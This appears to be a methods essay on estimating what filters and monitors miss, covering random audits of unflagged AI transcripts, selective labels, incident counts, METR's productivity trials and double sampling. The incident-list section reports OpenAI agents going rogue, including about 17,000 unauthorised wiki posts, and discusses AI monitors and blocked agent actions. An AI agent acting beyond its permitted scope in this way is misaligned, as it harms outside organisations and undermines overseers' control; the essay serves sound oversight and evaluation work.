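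Recording what makes a conversation suspicious makes it easier to estimate how many failures the monitor missed. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely as others to break its Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. Suppose a fifth of unflagged conversations show this sign. An estimate based only on those would overstate the number of missed failures by about two thirds. But if software marks the sign in every conversation, reviewers can sample randomly from both groups, read extra conversations from the suspicious one, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of unflagged conversations. They can also read transcripts they pick on a hunch, as long as they keep those separate from the random samples.

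### A sampling design from health records

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) develops this kind of audit for software that searches electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers read the charts of every patient the software identifies and of a random sample of the others. The sampling plan sets each patient's chance of selection, so the analyst doesn't have to model why some charts went unread. The method also has a formula for choosing the sample size in advance and an exact limit on how many patients the software missed when the sample contains no missed patients.

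The new method was tested in 162 simulated settings with 3,000 patients each. Calculating recall from only the reviewed charts, without weighting, overstated it by 12.9 percentage points on average. The new method overstated recall by about half a point, and its 95% intervals for the accuracy measures contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. A small bias remains because recall is a ratio, so an unbiased count of missed patients doesn't give an exactly unbiased recall. In a stress test, patients with the condition had 1.2 times the odds of being selected for part of the sample. Even this mild departure from random sampling lowered the recall estimates and made the intervals less reliable.

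People had read every chart in a set of real breast cancer records from Duke University's health system, so the software's true recall was known. For cancers that returned within three years, it was 63.0%. Repeated samples of 125 charts gave an average estimate of 65.5%, but most individual estimates fell anywhere between 45% and 87%.

The method should carry over to transcripts because it needs only a complete list of them and a random draw, but the sample would need to be larger. The software missed a returning cancer in about 1.7% of the Duke patients it had cleared, whereas the monitor in the earlier example missed a failure in 0.2% of unflagged transcripts. Reviewers would therefore need to read more than eight times as many transcripts to find the same number of misses.

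Tang and colleagues also tried using a first round of reviews to decide which records to review next. This reduced the error by about 4% when missed cases were concentrated among high-risk patients, but did not consistently help with the Duke records. It could help more if a monitor's scores were very informative. Suppose 180 of the 198 missed failures are among the 9,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. Reading 250 of those and 250 of the other 90,000 would cut the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 198 to 113. But the low-scoring sample would usually contain no failures, so reviewers would still know little about that group.

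### When a decision prevents the outcome

Reviewers can go back to an unflagged transcript, but some decisions prevent the outcome from happening. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in judges' bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. The same problem arises when a person or monitor blocks an AI agent's action, because nobody can observe whether it would have caused harm.

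D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from lending. A company can check an AI system's decision to refuse a loan that a human officer approved, because it knows whether the borrower repaid. It can't check the system's decision to approve a loan that the officer refused.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in judges' strictness to address this problem. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges. It removes those the algorithm ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, then compares the failure rates. This works best if the judges see similar defendants, and it still provides no outcomes for people whom even the lenient judges kept in jail.

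With random assignment, the decision-maker can serve as a selection instrument. Suppose a company sends each of an agent's proposed actions to one of two people, chosen at random:

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and harmless | 81% | 83% |
| Approved and harmful | 9% | 3% |
| Blocked, outcome unknown | 10% | 14% |

We want to know what share of all proposed actions would cause harm if nobody blocked any. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give a formula that in this case divides the difference in harmful approvals by the difference in approval rates. The result is (9 − 3) / (90 − 86), or 150%, which is impossible. The formula requires the gap between the approvers' chances of approving an action to be unrelated to how likely the action is to cause harm, and that condition fails here because B is better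 than A at recognising harmful actions. Chen, Li and Mao consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong, so they also derive bounds. We know from A's record that at least 9% of actions are harmful, and from B's that at least 83% are harmless, so the share is between 9% and 17%. Either record alone would give a wider range. D'Amour explains how a similar combination of two decision systems narrows the bounds on a third system that nobody has yet deployed.

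Differences in accuracy can be hard to see in approval rates. In an example from *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, one judge finds 95% of negligent people liable and 5% of careful ones, while another finds 55% and 45%. Overall, they find 59% and 51% of people liable, so they might look like similar judges who differ slightly in strictness.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in some of the missing labels where experts agree. For example, if every reviewer would block an action, the analyst could assume that it was harmful. However, this treats any mistake that all the reviewers share as correct.

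### What a list of incidents can reveal

A published list of AI failures has passed through both detection and disclosure. Forlini reports that OpenAI had described 19 incidents of misbehaving agents by October 16, 2026. The expected length of such a list is

number of runs × failure rate × chance of detection × chance of disclosure.

A list of 19 fits very different failure rates, as these invented figures show:

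| Runs | Failures detected and disclosed | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 38 per million |
| 1 million | 1% | 1,900 per million |
| 100 million | 50% | 0.4 per million |
| 100 million | 1% | 19 per million |

Trends are just as hard to infer. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI often discovered or disclosed them months later. Agents may have misbehaved more in May and June, or the company may have run more agents then or searched those records more thoroughly. Some later incidents may still be undiscovered. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so future lists could grow even if failures become rarer. Running one monitor over random samples of transcripts from every month would make the comparison fairer, if its recall was similar throughout.

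Disclosure rules also change. OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework in September, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). Earlier that month, outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. By September 26, the company had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). We can't divide 19 by 100 to get a disclosure rate, because one incident may affect many organisations. The wiki posts could also count as one incident or as 17,000.

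Comparing two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a company found 20 incidents and outside researchers found 10, with 8 in common. The company found 80% of the researchers' incidents, and if it also found 80% of all incidents, the total would be about 25. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both groups to find.

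According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs over about five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and no highest-severity alerts. If it reviewed 20 million runs and could detect every highest-severity case, the true rate of such cases would be below about 1 in 7 million with 95% confidence. If it could detect only a tenth of them, the limit would be about 1 in 700,000.

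## When is it better to change how the data are collected?

A company that reads a random sample of unflagged transcripts collects some of the data its monitor would have left out, so it has less to correct afterwards. Evaluators can often do something similar with other filters, but this takes time and money, and it works only if the missing cases still exist. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had to choose between correcting its data and changing how it collected them in early 2026, because programmers in its study of AI coding tools had begun to hold back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

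### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Across 246 tasks, those where AI was allowed took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

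METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
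| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, but METR worried more about missing tasks and developers than about sampling error. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to join. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

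Random assignment still allows a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submitted. But the estimand is AI's effect on all their work, and developers chose which tasks to submit based on the effect they expected. Positivity fails for any task that a developer would never submit for fear of having to do it without AI. Nobody listed the withheld tasks, so they are also missing cases.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more basic problem, because the finished tasks in the two conditions may differ in difficulty. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

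A simple calculation shows how much withholding could matter. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on submitted tasks, and that withheld tasks would take equally long on average without AI. If developers withheld 30% of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time those took, the overall saving is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Share of tasks withheld | AI saves 20% on them | AI saves 50% | AI saves 90% |
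|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 30% | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| 50% | 12% | 27% | 47% |

We can't tell from METR's survey which row applies, because it measured the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. The 90% column matches the developer who compared two hours with 20, but that comparison was a forecast, and the first trial showed that such forecasts can be very wrong.

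METR believes its estimates are probably lower bounds on the time saved. That would follow if developers could tell which tasks AI speeds up most, even if they overestimate the speedup. TFD, an independent blogger, looked for evidence of this in the second trial's data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%.

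These differences are only weak evidence for METR's explanation, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, preferring those that gave larger differences, and didn't calculate how uncertain the estimates were. TFD also made a rough allowance for selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the estimated saving to 20%. TFD says that it can't truly correct for selection, because the data contain nothing about the missing tasks.

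The change between the trials is also hard to interpret because results might vary with the people and projects studied. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, if effects varied as much as they do between medical and economic trials, 95% of repeats of the first trial with different people and projects would fall between 55% less time and 193% more. The second trial's results are well inside that range, so they could have occurred even if AI hadn't improved at all.

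METR concluded that the second trial was "only very weak evidence" about how much the speedup had grown, and began redesigning the study instead of publishing a corrected estimate.

### Six alternatives

METR listed six other ways to study productivity, each with its own weaknesses:

| Design | What it improves | What it worsens or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Fewer developers withhold or abandon tasks | Costs more, and a short burst of work may be unusual |
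| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to work without AI | No randomised comparison, and work done without AI is absent |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover many kinds of work | People misjudge their own speed, and many don't reply |
| Fixed tasks chosen by METR | Developers can't withhold tasks | The tasks may not resemble their real work |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No developers to recruit | Doesn't directly measure how much people gain |
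| Randomising whole developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and estimates are less precise |

METR has tried several of these. METR (2026) analysed ordinary use by collecting 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code. A judge model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, which implied that staff were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with it. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds, partly because people use AI on tasks where they expect it to help. The transcripts therefore leave out the tasks that AI helps least. The second trial probably had the opposite problem of leaving out the tasks that AI helps most.

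Questionnaires are also filtered by who responds, and the answers can be inaccurate. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed had responded, and participants in the first trial had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

The fixed-task design seems to deal best with people's reluctance to work without AI, because it doesn't need a group without AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This measures the newer model's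 advantage over the older one on a single task, not the benefit of using AI over working without it.

Comparing AI with no AI is also getting harder for a reason other than withholding. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before AI tools existed. If so, a trial would overstate the gain over how people worked in the past, even if every developer complied. A study could instead compare how long tasks take with AI to estimates of how long they would once have taken, though this baseline would not be measured. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* puts the cost of such a test at roughly $10,000 for each new model, assuming 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI.

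Tests of agents working alone avoid the difficulties with human participants but have others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

Changing the design can also change the estimand. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who used to spend four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four code changes. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now writes four documents and makes eight code changes in the same eight hours. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a 33% gain in speed. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a 50% gain. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the engineer's work lies between the two. A trial that collects tasks before AI changes people's habits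 will tend to give an estimate closer to the lower figure, and transcripts will tend to give one closer to the higher figure.

### Grading 200 silent conversations

The operator of the chatbot with 360 ratings has an easier problem, because the log still contains the 9,640 conversations that nobody rated. The operator can choose 200 of them at random and have people grade them, a method called double sampling. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) traces the design to Jerzy Neyman in 1938. Hansen and Hurwitz applied it to surveys in 1946, by posting a questionnaire to everyone and then interviewing a random sample of those who didn't reply.

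Let S be 1 if a silent conversation is in the follow-up sample, and let η be its chance of selection, here 200 / 9,640. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ (Rᵢ + Sᵢ / η) · Yᵢ.

Each original rating counts once, and each graded conversation counts 48.2 times. If graders approve 163 of the 200, the estimate is (160 + 163 × 48.2) / 10,000, or about 80%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With only the ratings, the worst-case range was 96 points wide.

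This is inverse probability weighting with weights that the operator knows. It doesn't matter why users stayed silent, because the follow-up sample represents all the silent users. The original ratings add very little precision, and grading 200 conversations drawn from the whole log would have been almost as precise. Double sampling helps more when many users leave ratings at the start. If half the users had done so, the same 200 grades would have given a margin of error of about 3 points.

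In *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues recommend double sampling for health records that may be missing not at random (MNAR). They find corrections after the fact unsatisfying because these "are not guaranteed to yield concrete conclusions". Double sampling also needs assumptions, but only about the follow-up. Every kind of case with a missing outcome must have some chance of being selected, and among similar ones, whether the researchers obtain the outcome must not depend on what it is.

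The follow-up must also measure the same outcome as the original data, a condition Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. For the chatbot, graders must give the verdicts that users would have given. If graders approve every conversation silent users liked and half of those silent users disliked, the estimate rises from 80% to 89%, and grading more conversations won't bring it down. The operator could check the graders against the ratings that 360 users left, though graders may make different mistakes on silent users' conversations.

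### People who refuse the follow-up

Asking the silent users would avoid relying on graders' judgement, but some won't answer. Levis and colleagues point out the same difference in medicine, where patients can ignore a telephone survey but researchers can usually read a chart without the patient's help. Researchers often have to choose between measuring the right outcome for only some people and measuring a possibly less suitable one for everyone. Paying people to answer can also change what they say, and they may remember events differently if asked long afterwards.

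Coppock and colleagues handle refusals by calculating worst-case bounds only for the people who refuse twice. If 140 of 200 silent users answer and 115 of them are satisfied, the chatbot's quality is between 57% and 86%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is 29 points wide instead of 96. If only 2% of the 200 answered, as with METR's emails, the range would still be about 94 points wide.

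Researchers can get much higher response rates by concentrating their effort on a small sample of the people who didn't respond. In Coppock and colleagues' survey experiment, 536 of 1,980 participants didn't complete the second questionnaire. The researchers offered a random 100 of them $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 responded. The worst-case range for the experiment's effect shrank from 3.25 points to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 6, although it still included zero. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a postal survey in two states with response rates of 27% and 39%. When 1,300 people who hadn't replied were followed up with payments and a shorter questionnaire, more than 90% answered.

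Large surveys use random follow-ups to save money. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey telephoned only a random subsample, and NORC describes a similar step in the American Community Survey. A model of the missing data can help a survey agency decide how large the follow-up should be. In *Stop or Continue Data Collection* (2015), the agency fills in the missing answers under an MNAR model, then simulates follow-ups of different sizes before paying for one.

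### Letting some cases past the filter

An evaluator who controls the filter can let through a small random share of cases regardless of the filter's result. This restores positivity, because every case then has some chance of being included. Suppose a benchmark builder has 10,000 candidate questions, and a panel of models solves 9,000 of them. The builder publishes the 1,000 hard questions, plus a separate random set of 180 from the 9,000. If a new model scores 40% on the hard set and 95% on the random set, its estimated score on the whole pool is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 95%, or 89.5%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The hard set can still be used to compare strong models.

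A program should make the random choice before anyone looks at the cases, because people tend to pick the interesting ones. Random audits of unflagged transcripts work the same way, and reading an extra transcript does no harm. But if a company approved one in 100 of the actions its monitor blocked, to learn how many were harmless, the harmful ones could do real damage. It could instead run the sampled actions in a simulated environment, if the simulation is realistic enough to show the harm.

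### Keeping rejected cases

An easier precaution is to save what the filter rejects. Benchmark builders can keep the discarded questions and each panel model's answers, and red teams can log failed attempts along with successful ones. The rejected cases are then available when a new model is evaluated, and only that model's outcomes on them are missing. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since 400,000 attempts would fit in four gigabytes if each took up ten kilobytes.

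The record should include the model version, the judge version, the filter's score and each case's chance of being kept. It's also worth running the model on a sample of rejected cases straight away, because once a developer retires a model, evaluators can no longer use a saved prompt to find out how that model would have responded.

Privacy is a more serious limit. Some users leave no rating because they don't want anyone to look at their conversation, and grading unrated conversations means having people read them. An operator can ask for permission first, but this adds another filter, because users who agree may differ from those who don't. Saved attack prompts can also be dangerous if they leak. A company could keep a count of rejected cases and a small, well-protected random sample of them, and delete the rest.

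### Randomising incentives

When people decide what enters the data, an evaluator can vary their incentives to take part. METR paid $150 an hour in its first trial and $50 in its second, but the AI tools and most of the developers also changed, so comparing the trials can't isolate the effect of pay. If METR had randomly offered each developer in the second trial one of the two rates, pay could have served as a selection instrument.

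In the earlier illustration, AI saves 4% on the 70% of tasks that developers submit and 50% on the rest. If developers submitted 70% of their tasks when paid $50 an hour and 90% when paid $150, the average time saving on submitted tasks would be 4% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. That gap would reveal the selection and imply that AI saves 50% on the extra tasks. If AI also saves 50% on the remaining 10%, the overall saving is again 18%. This method works only if pay doesn't change how much time AI saves on a given task and METR has a list of every task that developers considered.

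If developers listed all their planned tasks before choosing which to submit, METR could also use double sampling, paying extra for a random few of the withheld tasks. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours without AI would cost $3,000. METR expects randomised trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. Some developers might refuse any payment, and METR would then need bounds for their tasks.

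METR has suggested a related change to its questionnaire. It asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up AI for a month, but nobody had to act on their answer. A future survey could remove some respondents' AI access with a known probability, which would give everyone a reason to answer carefully. People who depend heavily on AI might then decline to take part.

### When it's too late to collect more

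Sometimes correction is the only option left. A developer may have retired the model without saving its outputs, or a company may have deleted the rejected cases. Users may not remember a conversation from last year. An experiment run today can't recover the tasks that developers withheld in late 2025, because the tools and the developers' habits have changed since.

For those tasks, sensitivity analysis can still show what would have to be true for a conclusion to hold. If developers withheld 30% of their tasks and AI cut the time spent on the rest by 4%, it must have cut the time on the withheld tasks by at least 24% for the overall saving to be at least 10%. For AI to have made no difference overall, the withheld tasks must have taken about 9% longer with it.
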